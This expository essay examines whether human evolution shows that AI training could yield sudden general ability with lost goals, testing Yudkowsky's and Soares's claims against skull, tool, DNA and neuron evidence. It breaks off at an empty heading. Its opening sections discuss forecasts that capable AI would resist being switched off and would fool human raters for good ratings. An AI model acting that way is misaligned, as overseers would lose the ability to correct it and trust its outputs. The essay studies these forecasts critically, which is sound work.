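# Human evolution as evidence about sudden general intelligence and lost goals in AI training

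## The argument from human evolution and the four claims it rests on

The argument from human evolution treats the origin of *Homo sapiens* as a precedent for the training of powerful AI. It belongs to AI safety, the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Its best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. They argue that natural selection worked on the genes of apes for millions of years by the single criterion of reproduction, and produced a species that flies to the Moon and takes contraceptives. They see the Moon landing as an example of general ability that appeared without being selected for, and contraception as a sign that the aim of reproduction was lost along the way. They expect AI training likewise to produce systems that become very capable quite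 suddenly while pursuing something other than what their builders trained them for.

### Selection, gradient descent and what they produce

Natural selection is the change in a population's make-up that occurs because some heritable variants leave more descendants than others. Biologists measure success under selection as inclusive genetic fitness, or "fitness" for short, which is an individual's effect on the number of copies of its genes in later generations, through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping kin spreads when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is the relatedness (one half for full siblings), *B* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and *C* is the number the helper gives up. A gene that causes its carrier to have one fewer child therefore spreads if it causes a full sibling to have more than two extra.

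Natural selection spreads even beneficial mutations slowly. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on how fast machine intelligence might grow, gives the standard formulas. A mutation with a fitness advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of *N* the spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. For a 3% advantage among half a million individuals, that is 875 generations, or more than 20,000 years for humans. Spaceflight is only a few generations old, so such a mutation could not have spread through the population in response to it.

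Engineers train modern AI systems by gradient descent. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and big systems have many billions of them. Engineers choose a measure of error, called the loss, but do not set the weights by hand. A training program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is its slope with respect to every weight, and η sets the size of the step.

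Evolution and AI training are both outer optimizers, meaning that they shape a learner from outside. Yudkowsky and Soares focus on the case where the system being shaped starts to learn or plan for itself, as a human brain does. Genes specify part of the brain, and within-lifetime learning, everything a brain picks up between birth and death, supplies the rest. The brain is thus an inner learner, a system that an outer optimizer produced and that has beliefs and wants of its own. Those wants may not match the criterion by which the outer optimizer shaped the brain, and the whole argument depends on this possible mismatch.

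### Rockets and condoms

Yudkowsky put the argument into its current form in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with at least human ability across most fields) will kill everyone. Several items in the edition on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use human evolution as evidence. Once hominids began to generalize, they became capable enough to reach the Moon. But they were not strongly attached to fitness outside the ancestral environment (the conditions under which selection formed most human traits), even though selection there had optimized them for fitness alone. Yudkowsky concludes that even very intensive training on an exact, simple objective does not make the resulting mind adopt that objective.

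By his rough dating, farming began about 40,000 years into the 50,000 years that humans have had modern abilities, and even farming did not stop human behaviour from promoting fitness. That happened later, during a burst of technology that included contraception. If AI follows the same course, a capable system could behave well for a long time before anything goes wrong, and then many things could go wrong at once.

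In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares named the "sharp left turn", the predicted point at which a system's abilities start to work far outside its training but its alignment, the match between its aims and the ones its builders intended, does not. Humans, for example, reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* makes the same point with astrophysics and category theory. As for aims, Soares starts with an ape that eats because it is hungry and mates because mating feels good, not for the sake of fitness, which it cannot reason about. Humans can reason about fitness, but they did not switch to eating and mating based on calculations about gene copies. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

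Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to general readers in chapter 4 of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Why abilities would carry over and aims would not

A single historical case is weak evidence for a prediction, and neither man relies on it alone. They also propose a mechanism, an asymmetry between beliefs and aims, that would explain the human case and apply to AI.

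The argument begins with beliefs. A forager who is wrong about where the water is goes thirsty, and a network that is wrong about the next word in a text gets a higher loss. In Yudkowsky's phrase, reality "hits back" at wrong predictions, and it does so in every domain. Fixing a faulty way of forming beliefs in one domain also tends to help in the others, so very different training histories should push learners toward the same good habits of reasoning. Soares likens this to a well with sloping sides, where a system slides toward the same place wherever it starts. This happens because one simple logical structure underlies all the separate lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every sum. Because that structure isn't specific to the training environment, the learned reasoning keeps working outside it.

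Selection does not shape aims in the same way. Suppose one ancestor on the savanna eats sweet things because they taste good, and another eats them because she has worked out that calories will raise her fitness. Where the sweet things are ripe fruit, both eat the same meals and leave the same number of children, so selection favors neither aim. The same holds for any two aims that lead to equally good scores during training. Soares calls the aim a free parameter because the selection or training that makes a mind reason better does not determine what the reasoning is for.

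A distribution shift then occurs, meaning that the system meets situations different from those that shaped it. The human case is unusual because humans caused the shift themselves, as Steven Byrnes stresses in his review of the debate, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). Better reasoning led to new technology and new options, from ice cream to hormonal birth control, and those options separated things that used to go together, such as sweetness and nourishment, or sex and children. On this account, the growth in ability also exposes the mismatch in aims.

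Soares argues that greater intelligence does not realign the aims either. He observes that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to rewire themselves so that they enjoy a meal only insofar as it helps them reproduce. He also predicts that greater ability will break some of the alignment that training had achieved, because a system that pursues almost any aim does better if nobody switches it off, and this conflicts with a trained willingness to be switched off. Human evolution supports this last prediction only weakly, if at all, since selection never trained hominids to accept anything like being switched off.

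The asymmetry between beliefs and aims needs one qualification, because selection also left many false beliefs in place where they made no difference to survival, such as our ancestors' beliefs about the stars. But beliefs, unlike aims, continue to be corrected after the outer optimizer has done its work. People can correct their beliefs about the stars by looking through a telescope, but nothing they observe will show them that they ought to want more copies of their genes. The argument thus assumes a lasting source of correction for beliefs and none for aims. AI could well differ from evolution on aims, because people can watch an AI system and keep correcting it. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people are a poor substitute for reality here, because human raters make systematic errors and a capable system can earn a good rating by fooling them.

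In a follow-up post, Soares responds to a related objection from an imagined version of the researcher Vivek Hebbar. Every step of gradient descent, the objection goes, carries some information about what to aim for as well as how to get it, so with a sound objective one could train until the system is both capable and aligned. Soares replies that this assumes all of the system's gains come from training. He expects many to come from elsewhere, in the way that much of human ability is stored in culture and textbooks rather than in genomes. This seems to be one of the cruxes. If gradient descent supplies most of an AI's ability up to the dangerous level, training can correct the AI's aims as its ability grows, and human evolution is much weaker evidence about what will happen. The reply also creates a problem for Soares's side, because critics use the same fact about culture to explain away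 the human jump.

Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope reverse the asymmetry and hold that alignment should generalize further than capabilities. Byrnes illustrates their case with a super-plague, which he has no idea how to make and is firmly against making. Learning what people want is usually easier than learning how to bring it about, so an AI that has learned human preferences could apply them to feats that no human can perform. The human case suggests an objection, because people can understand an aim without adopting it, as biology students do with fitness. But hominids had their appetites long before anyone had the concept of fitness, whereas a language model has usually been trained on a great deal of text about human wishes before its developers train it to act on them. Evolution cannot show whether this difference in order matters, so the question needs experiments on neural networks.

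### From returns on intelligence to a threshold

Yudkowsky used the human example for a different purpose in his earlier work. In late 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson held a long written debate, later collected as a book, on whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. The 2013 report continued that debate. Its central question is how much an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, and whether the process fizzles out, like a nuclear pile with too little uranium, or runs away.

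Yudkowsky used hominid evolution as evidence about those returns. If each gain in cognition required exponentially more selection than the last, he argued, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step to *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained hominid. By his rough figures, the later step took 1.8 million years and the earlier one 3.2 million. Steeply diminishing returns should also have left humans with close rivals, because chimpanzees would have had time to develop a simple form of language while hominids slowly developed complex grammar. Chimpanzees developed no such language. Humans also made their gains without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, as an AI might, so on this argument self-modifying machines would advance faster.

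In 2013, humans' inability to modify their own minds marked them as the slow case, but Soares uses it as evidence that a mind can cross the decisive threshold without self-modification. He says in a footnote that the sharp left turn does not depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly rewrites itself into a better AI. Humans lack the understanding and control of their own minds to do that, yet they outstrip the other animals. The threshold he means is "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack.

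This was more a change of emphasis than a change of view. Yudkowsky had tentatively suggested a threshold in the 2008 debate, but the time since the split from chimpanzees leaves room for a good deal of ordinary adaptation. The 2013 report also grants that selection on hominid brains "almost certainly increased", perhaps by a lot, so one cannot firmly conclude that improvement got easier as brains got better. This does little to weaken an argument about returns, which requires only that returns did not collapse. It is a bigger problem for an argument that general ability arrived suddenly while selection continued as before.

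### The four claims

In its full form the argument combines four claims, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

1. The gain in generality was sudden. Within a short stretch of evolutionary time, hominids went from the range of abilities of other apes to one that turned out to include mathematics and rocketry. If the change was gradual, AI developers can expect a long series of intermediate systems on which to notice bad aims and repair them.
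2. The optimizer did not change. Selection kept working on brains in the same way and with about the same force, while its results leapt ahead. If selection on brains intensified, a large gain has an ordinary explanation, namely more selection, and no hidden threshold follows from it.
3. The pursuit of fitness failed to carry over. Under modern conditions people no longer want, or no longer do, what selection favoured. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace are among those who dispute this.
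4. Gradient descent resembles selection closely enough for the lesson to transfer. If the likeness is only superficial, the human story can be true in every detail and still tell AI developers little.

The claims about suddenness and an unchanged optimizer support the part of the argument about ability. The claim about fitness supports the part about aims, and it could be true even if the part about ability is wrong, because a species could lose its attachment to fitness gradually, and an AI could drift from its training objective just as gradually. That would still be a serious problem, but there would be more time to respond.

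### Existence proof and forecast

People on both sides often argue past each other because the example has two uses. One is as an existence proof, which shows that something can happen. A single counterexample refutes the belief that enough optimization on a simple, exact criterion always yields a mind that pursues that criterion, and humans are one if the claim about fitness holds. Yudkowsky uses the case this way when he says it is enough to "trash entire categories of naive alignment proposals", and this use is sound. But the human example refutes only a principle about all outer optimizers. It does not refute the narrower view that gradient descent in particular, with people watching, tends to instil the intended aim.

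Soares forecasts that AI training will by default go as human evolution went when he writes that alignment will "predictably" fail to generalize. His forecast requires all four claims and depends most on the asymmetry. Byrnes, who shares much of his worry, thinks evolution is fine for illustrating true statements about learning algorithms in general. But he does not trust it to show how one specific algorithm will behave, because "learning algorithms" is too broad a category to support such inferences.

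A commenter on Soares's post argues that AGI will resemble human evolution in some respects and differ in others, and that any alignment method that works will exploit at least one of the differences. The commenter concludes that the comparison with humans does not help distinguish good methods from bad ones, and imagines someone before the industrial revolution reasoning that matter and energy are equivalent, that people would soon command vast amounts of energy, and that they would therefore soon create vast amounts of matter. The premises are correct, but the forecast fails because creating even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy.

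Yudkowsky anticipated such resistance in *AGI Ruin*, where he complains that sceptics give great weight to data that contain no case of an outer optimizer producing a general intelligence, and little to the one case that exists, human evolution. He is right that there is only one, but a single case cannot show which of its features mattered. The result may have depended on selection's lack of foresight, on the limit to what a genome can pass on, or on the hundreds of generations selection needed to respond to anything the evolving creatures invented.

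## Fossils, tools and ancient DNA: how sudden was the change, and did selection change with it?

Physical remains provide evidence about the claims that humans gained generality suddenly and that selection continued unchanged while they did. Palaeontologists have measured the skulls of hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Archaeologists have counted the steps needed to make hominin tools, and geneticists can now track selection in DNA from old skeletons. None of these methods measures generality directly, so how sudden the change looks depends a good deal on which proxy researchers use.

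### Brain volume

Palaeontologists estimate the size of an extinct species' brain by measuring the cavity of the skull. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives the averages below, compared with 405 millilitres (ml) for a living chimpanzee. The dates are commonly used rough estimates, and many of these species overlapped in time.

| Species | Approximate date | Mean volume | Skulls |
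|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 3–2 million | 461 ml | 9 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.3–1.5 million | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.9–1.5 million | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.6–0.1 million | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000–200,000 | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 400,000–40,000 | 1,415 ml | 25 |
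| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 300,000–12,000 | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

Average brain volume more than tripled, then fell by about 11%, so modern people have smaller brains than mammoth hunters did. These averages rest on very few skulls, and even a single skull can be hard to measure. One from Ngawi in Java measured 870 ml by water displacement and 959 ml by digital scan.

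*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) suggests that the tripling of brain size happened mostly in two periods of growth. Gingerich pooled fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls spanning 3.19 million years, or 127,600 generations of 25 years. When he grouped the skulls into blocks of 100,000 years, he found almost no growth from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, another standstill until 700,000, and then growth again until about 10,000 years ago. At 25 years per generation, the two periods of growth lasted about 20,000 and 28,000 generations.

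Gingerich also compared the long-run rate with the rate from one generation to the next. Over the whole series, brain volume rose by about 13 standard deviations, or roughly 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. He estimated that the typical change in a single generation was about 0.15 standard deviations, almost exactly the median that biologists find in living species. If every change had been an increase, the entire rise would have taken fewer than 90 generations, a little over 2,000 years. No population could keep that up, because it would run out of heritable variation. But the calculation shows that most of the changes cancelled each other, and that selection for bigger brains was far weaker than it could have been.

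Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, attacked the question differently. A rising trend across many species can come about because each new species starts out with a bigger brain, or because brains grow during the lifetime of each species, and a single line through all the skulls mixes these up. So they split the date of every skull into two numbers: the average date *T* of its species, and the gap between that average and the skull's own date *t*. In outline, their model was

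log(volume) = *a* + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂(*t* − *T*) + terms for body mass and for how closely the species were related.

A large *b*₁ would point to a trend in brain size between species, and a large *b*₂ to an increase within them. With 285 skulls, the researchers found a clear effect within species and no reliable one between them. The number of times a lineage had split did not predict brain size either. Body mass was correlated with brain size between species but not within them. The researchers suggest that the larger bodies of new species allowed earlier gains in relative brain size to persist.

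The growth also got faster. Early species such as *Australopithecus africanus* have shallow slopes, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo heidelbergensis* have steeper ones, and Neanderthals have the steepest. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, likewise got the best fit from a model in which brain size relative to body size rose at an accelerating rate, although a model with acceleration and no preferred direction fit the data nearly as well.

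There are reasons to be careful with this result. 184 of the 285 skulls have no matching estimate of body mass, so Püschel and colleagues drew one at random from the range for the species. They ran each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, varying the doubtful dates and species labels, and the result held. Tattersall and colleagues would still object that palaeontologists recognize too few species, in which case some "growth within a species" is really one species replacing another. They describe the increase as episodic and irregular. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* takes a middle view, describing a gradual trend with large steps about 1.9 million and 100,000 years ago. The earlier step was an expansion of 80%.

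Even if a jump in this record is real, selection may have had a lot of time to work during it. Gingerich used 100,000-year blocks because the skulls can seldom be dated more precisely, and 100,000 years is 4,000 generations, so a change that looks instantaneous on a graph could have taken thousands of generations.

Tattersall and colleagues count at least three separate lineages of *Homo* whose brains enlarged in parallel. Neanderthals ended up with larger brains than living people have but never developed anything like modern technology, so brain volume alone does not explain why modern humans developed it.

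### Stone tools

Stone tools last, so they give the longest record of what hominins could do. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, used this record to look for the beginning of cumulative culture, learned knowledge that people pass on and improve until no individual could have invented it alone. They measured the complexity of each way of making a tool by counting its "procedural units", which are something like the steps in a recipe. *Measuring the complexity of lithic technology* had proposed this method because archaeologists tended to judge complexity by eye, which made circular arguments easy.

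To judge whether a tool took more steps than one individual could manage unaided, Paige and Perreault set a standard using the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, experiments in which people with no experience tried to flake stone, and flaking at random. According to ASU News, in *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), hominin tools took 1 to 6 steps from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, within reach of a beginner. From then until 600,000 years ago they took 4 to 7, at or slightly above the standard. After that the range widened quickly, to between 5 and 18. Scientific American describes a 2.6-million-year-old sharpened flake from Ethiopia that took 3 steps and a blade from Finland, about 10,000 years old, that took 19.

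The date of 600,000 years ago is best read as the latest date by which hominins depended on each other's knowledge. The beginners in the experiments were modern humans, who may work out more about flaking stone without training than *Homo habilis* could. If so, the experiments overestimate what early hominins could work out for themselves, and those hominins could have depended on each other's knowledge sooner. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture in roughly the same period, 750,000 to 125,000 years ago. It uses different evidence, which is that people today find late handaxes and stone-tipped spears very hard to learn to make by watching alone.

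The date of the break depends on how the tools are measured. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* scores how deeply the steps nest inside one another, as when a toolmaker prepares an edge to strike a flake. By this measure, the earliest stone industry, the Oldowan, overlaps with chimpanzee tool use, and the clear rise comes with the Acheulean, the handaxe industry that followed. This rise came more than a million years before the jump in the number of steps.

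The handaxe then changed very little for over a million years. *The acheulean handaxe* points to change speeding up markedly only after handaxes disappeared, 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, checked the dated Oldowan sites in Africa and found no gap long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the knowledge of how to make stone tools and had to reinvent it.

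So tools changed more abruptly than brains did. The change in tools came late, but it was still 24,000 generations ago, probably before *Homo sapiens* existed.

### Was there a human revolution?

Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, has long argued for a much sharper break. Skulls looked more or less modern well before people left much sign of modern behaviour. Ornaments, figurines and carved bone became common after about 50,000 years ago, most strikingly in Europe. Klein proposed that a mutation at about that time rewired the brain without altering its size or shape, perhaps by making fully modern language possible. On this account, a single mutation made the difference between an unusually clever ape and a species that would reach the Moon. Klein's proposal is the closest archaeology comes to the story Yudkowsky tells, and its date matches his.

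Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks answered him in 2000 with a review, *The revolution that wasn't*. They argued that archaeologists had mistaken the arrival of modern people in Europe for the origin of modern behaviour. The supposed signs of the revolution, including blades, bone tools, pigments and materials that people had carried over long distances, appear piecemeal in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier.

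In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) used two more decades of finds to test three popular scenarios: that modern behaviour arrived as a package, that it built up gradually across the whole of Africa, and that it followed directly from a change in the brain. They rejected all three, including the gradual one that many of Klein's critics had preferred. Innovations appeared at different times in different regions, lasted for a while and often vanished. Scerri and Will think people had similar mental capacities throughout, and that population size and contact between groups strongly influenced which ones they used. The introduction to Templeton World Charity Foundation's interview with them, *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition with Eleanor Scerri Manuel Will*, calls the popular story of a late cognitive revolution "almost certainly wrong".

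According to *The acheulean handaxe*, many markers of modern behaviour appear sporadically at African sites 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, disappear between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and return later at different times. The disappearance is hard to reconcile with any theory that a mutation improved the brain, because a mutation that had spread through the population would not disappear and return like this. The Neanderthal evidence is also hard to reconcile with such theories. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* notes that researchers later found one candidate DNA variant in Neanderthals, and that Neanderthal sites have yielded pigments, pierced beads and burials.

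Genetics also makes these abilities harder to explain by a mutation 50,000 years ago. The deepest branches among living human populations separated well over 100,000 years ago, yet people from every branch have language, art and the ability to learn calculus. A mutation that produced these abilities 50,000 years ago would have had to spread afterwards through populations scattered across Africa, Asia and Australia.

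Klein's hypothesis is hard to rule out, because rewiring in the brain leaves no mark on a skull, and symbolic objects do become much more common after his date. But there is little positive evidence for the mutation. Without it, the most abrupt version of a sudden mental change can no longer be dated, and the origin of the ability moves back to sometime in the few hundred thousand years before Klein's date.

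### Years, generations and the history of life

Much of the disagreement over whether the change was "sudden" comes from the choice of timescale. The table below uses Miller, Barton and Nunn's figure of 7.43 million years for the split from chimpanzees, though other estimates differ by a million years or more. The table also assumes 25 years per generation and a round 4 billion years for the history of life. The last column scales that history to a single year.

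| Starting point | Years ago | Generations | Share of the history of life | If that history took a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | 7.43 million | 297,000 | 0.19% | 16 hours |
| Tools beyond one person's invention | 600,000 | 24,000 | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| Earliest *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 12,000 | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |
| Klein's proposed mutation | 50,000 | 2,000 | 0.0013% | 7 minutes |
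| Farming | 10,000 | 400 | 0.00025% | 79 seconds |
| Industry | 250 | 10 | 0.000006% | 2 seconds |

The right-hand columns are weaker evidence of sudden change than they seem, because most living species originated recently. Everything human looks instantaneous in those columns, but the polar bear lineage is younger than the human one and would count as even more sudden.

Generations are a better measure of time than years for the argument about AI, because natural selection acts roughly once per generation. By Yudkowsky's formula, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread from a single carrier to the whole population. At that rate, about 340 such mutations could have spread one after another since the split from chimpanzees, and selection works on many at once. About 14 could have spread in this way since the earliest *Homo sapiens*, two since Klein's date, and none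 since farming began.

Selection therefore had time to build the human mind step by step, though, as Soares says, it had no time to adapt the mind to rocket engineering. The numbers do not support a leap in the underlying capacity over a few steps of selection. The dramatic changes came afterwards, when people put that capacity to new uses.

Population growth illustrates how different those later changes look. By the usual rough estimates, there were a few million people when farming began, about a billion in 1800, and more than 8 billion now. If the population started at 5 million, it doubled about every 1,300 years until 1800 and has doubled about every 75 years since. Control over the environment is harder to quantify, but almost all of its growth falls in the last two rows of the table, so by this measure the change was sudden whichever timescale is used.

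The mismatch gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares. An observer who had measured skulls throughout the last 3 million years would have seen many intermediate forms but had very little reason to expect Moon landings. If AI systems improve as smoothly on the measures their developers track, a jump in what they can do to the world might still come as a surprise. This claim is more modest than the claim that generality itself jumps suddenly, and the physical record supports it much better. It also leaves developers a long series of intermediate systems to study, provided they know what to look for.

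### What "the optimizer did not change" could mean

The rule of natural selection has been the same for as long as there has been life. Biologists write its effect on a set of traits as

Δ*z* = *G*β,

where Δ*z* is the change in the average traits over one generation, *G* describes the heritable variation available, and β is the selection gradient, the direction and steepness in which a change of traits would raise fitness. If "the optimizer did not change" means that this equation went on applying, the claim is true. It is also true of beetles, and explains nothing about humans in particular.

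The inputs to the equation did change. A bigger brain needs more energy, so its value depends on what the animal can eat and what it can do with the brain. Researchers described in ASU News suggest that hominins of 3.4 to 2 million years ago relied on tools to get meat, marrow and organs, and that this led to changes in brain size and lifespan. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* describes tools altering the course of biological evolution, and the altered bodies and brains making new tools possible. Other people were also part of the environment. Once neighbours knew something worth learning, good learners had an advantage they could not have had among solitary apes. If skill or conversation attracted mates, selection favoured them in a way it had not before. Population size also affected *G*, because a larger population produces more new mutations.

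Püschel and colleagues reject the stronger reading of the claim, that selection for larger brains stayed about equally strong throughout the period. Because the slope differs from species to species, they infer that this selection varied in strength over time. They find the acceleration consistent with feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language. Their inference is open to some doubt, since faster growth might also come from more variation for selection to act on, or from a better diet that made a large brain easier to sustain. Either way, the faster growth has an ordinary explanation that requires no hidden threshold.

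Several genes that affect brain growth exist only in the human lineage. They include *ARHGAP11B* and the *NOTCH2NL* group, which arose when older genes were accidentally copied, and which increase the supply of cells that produce neurons in the cortex. Geneticists usually date the copying to several million years ago, and Neanderthals had these genes too. This is consistent with selection assembling the human mind from parts over a long time, rather than with a single late change. However, these dates are little evidence of how strong selection was, because the date of a mutation does not show how quickly it spread or why.

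The nearest counterpart in AI would be a training run in which the loss function stays fixed but the data change, partly because of what the model has already done. Most engineers would say that something about the training had changed.

### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Geneticists can use ancient DNA to track selection in recent times. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed the genomes of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, along with 6,438 modern ones. The main obstacle is migration. If farmers move into a region, their gene variants become more common there even when none of the variants is useful. The researchers therefore tested whether knowing when a person lived helped predict each variant's frequency, after accounting for that person's genetic relatedness to everyone else in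 the sample.

They found 479 places in the genome where selection had, with more than 99% probability, consistently made a variant more common or less common. Earlier scans had found a couple of dozen at most. The true number is probably in the thousands. Of 38 places that previous studies had reported outside the HLA region, a stretch of immune genes, 20 failed the new test.

In some of the clearest cases, selection reversed direction. One variant of the gene *TYK2*, which makes people with two copies highly susceptible to tuberculosis, rose in frequency from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago. Selection then turned against it, and it fell to about 3%. A variant that raises the risk of multiple sclerosis followed a similar course, probably because different diseases became common at different times. In the equation above, β changed sign within a few hundred generations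 while the rule stayed the same.

Selection on genes for blood, immunity and inflammation was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming, plausibly because of new diets, denser populations and life beside animals. In *How human evolution has been speeding up* (2026), the anthropologist John Hawks sees these results as confirming a model of accelerating human evolution that he and others proposed almost twenty years earlier. Akbari and colleagues also suggest that West Eurasians have experienced more selection, and of a different kind, in the last 10,000 years than before. But they think the simplest explanation for their findings is that the advantages of particular variants kept changing. About two thirds of the favoured variants are far older than the selection on them, so new mutations account for a third at most.

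Selection was still weak, with a median advantage of 0.86% at the selected places in the genome outside the immune region. At that strength, Yudkowsky's formula gives about 3,000 generations, or 76,000 years, for a new mutation to spread through a whole population of half a million. Akbari and colleagues estimate that directional selection caused only about 2% of all the change in variant frequencies over the period. Chance and fluctuating selection together caused far more.

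Akbari and colleagues combined the many small effects of variants that today go with higher scores on intelligence tests into a genetic score. It rose by about 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, with most of the rise before 2,000 years ago. This doesn't imply an equal gain in intelligence, because the genetic score predicts test results only in part and researchers derived it from people in industrial societies. The variants also overlap heavily with those that lower the risk factors for diabetes, so selection may have been acting on metabolism. Variants linked to brain volume showed no signal of selection. In Iceland over the past century, selection has gone against the variants that predict more schooling, the opposite of the long-term trend.

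So there is good evidence that the traits under selection kept changing after farming began, but only ambiguous evidence that selection affected cognition. None of this evidence covers the period when brains were growing fastest. Whalen, a reporter for The Debrief, quotes the geneticist David Reich, one of the study's senior researchers, conceding that researchers can't use ancient DNA to study what he considers the most important period of human evolution, 1 to 2 million years ago.

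### What bones and stones leave out

Archaeologists have to infer how early people thought from the objects that survive, which are a biased sample. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, looked at the belongings of three recent African forager peoples, whose minds are as modern as anyone's. They had few possessions, mostly made of wood, hide, fibre and other materials that rot, so an archaeologist in the far future would find little evidence that they had any symbolic life. The archaeologist Steven Mithen had thought it unlikely that early people would have made symbols only in perishable materials and none in bone or stone. Stibbard-Hawkes's evidence suggests that people can come very close to doing that.

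A carved figurine shows that its makers could think symbolically by the time they carved it, but the ability may be older, and a lack of earlier figurines doesn't show when it began. Since older objects have had longer to decay, the archaeological record tends to make abilities look later and more sudden than they were. The fossil record instead makes quick changes look slow when the dates of skulls are uncertain by tens of thousands of years, so a burst of growth over 500 generations would be very hard to distinguish from one over 5,000.

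Brain volume is a crude measure of mental ability. A cast of a skull does not show how many neurons the brain contained or how they were connected. Tattersall and colleagues use this limitation to defend a different kind of sudden change from Klein's. They argue that modern thought began when people with an already suitable brain invented language, and that this was a departure from the long trend of enlargement. They cite the recent shrinkage of the human brain in support. The shrinkage does show that ability doesn't always track volume, but not when or how fast the ability arose.

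Small-brained hominins show the same thing more clearly. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until perhaps 50,000 years ago and had a brain of about 430 ml, hardly larger than a chimpanzee's. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* nevertheless credits it with sophisticated tools.

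## Tests of apes and children: what separates a human mind from a chimpanzee's

Skull volume is a poor guide to ability, so researchers have also counted neurons and given apes and small children the same problems to solve. Their results bear on whether a single human brain is different in kind from a chimpanzee's or similar but much better at learning from other brains, a question that fossils leave open. Soares's threshold lies within the individual mind, so the answer affects how much we can learn about a single AI system from the human case.

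### A large primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators count neurons by turning brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei, then staining and counting the nuclei in small samples. The usual estimate for a human is 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a study from her group, reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. It also has the expected ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the deeper parts, and this ratio isn't the highest among primates. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons, which *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts at about three times that of a gorilla or an orangutan.

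The total number of neurons cannot explain human ability by itself, because elephants have more than humans. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, but 251 billion were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and only about 6 billion were elsewhere. Many neuroscientists therefore compare only the neurons in the cortex. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts that count at 12 to 16 billion in humans and 6 to 11 billion in other large-brained species, such as whales and elephants.

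This ranking is less certain than it looks. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, well over twice the human figure. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the whole human brain could have anywhere from 61 to 99 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies in which some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. Some of that variation may be measurement error, but nobody has shown that people at the low end have a different kind of mind.

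Quintin Pope says in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that the main architectural difference between human and other primate brains is probably scale. Neuron counts fit his view and make it harder to believe that humans evolved a new brain structure for reasoning. But they don't count against Yudkowsky, because adding neurons to a familiar design could either improve ability smoothly or produce new abilities past some threshold, and the neuron counts would be the same either way.

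### Toddlers and apes on the same sixteen tasks

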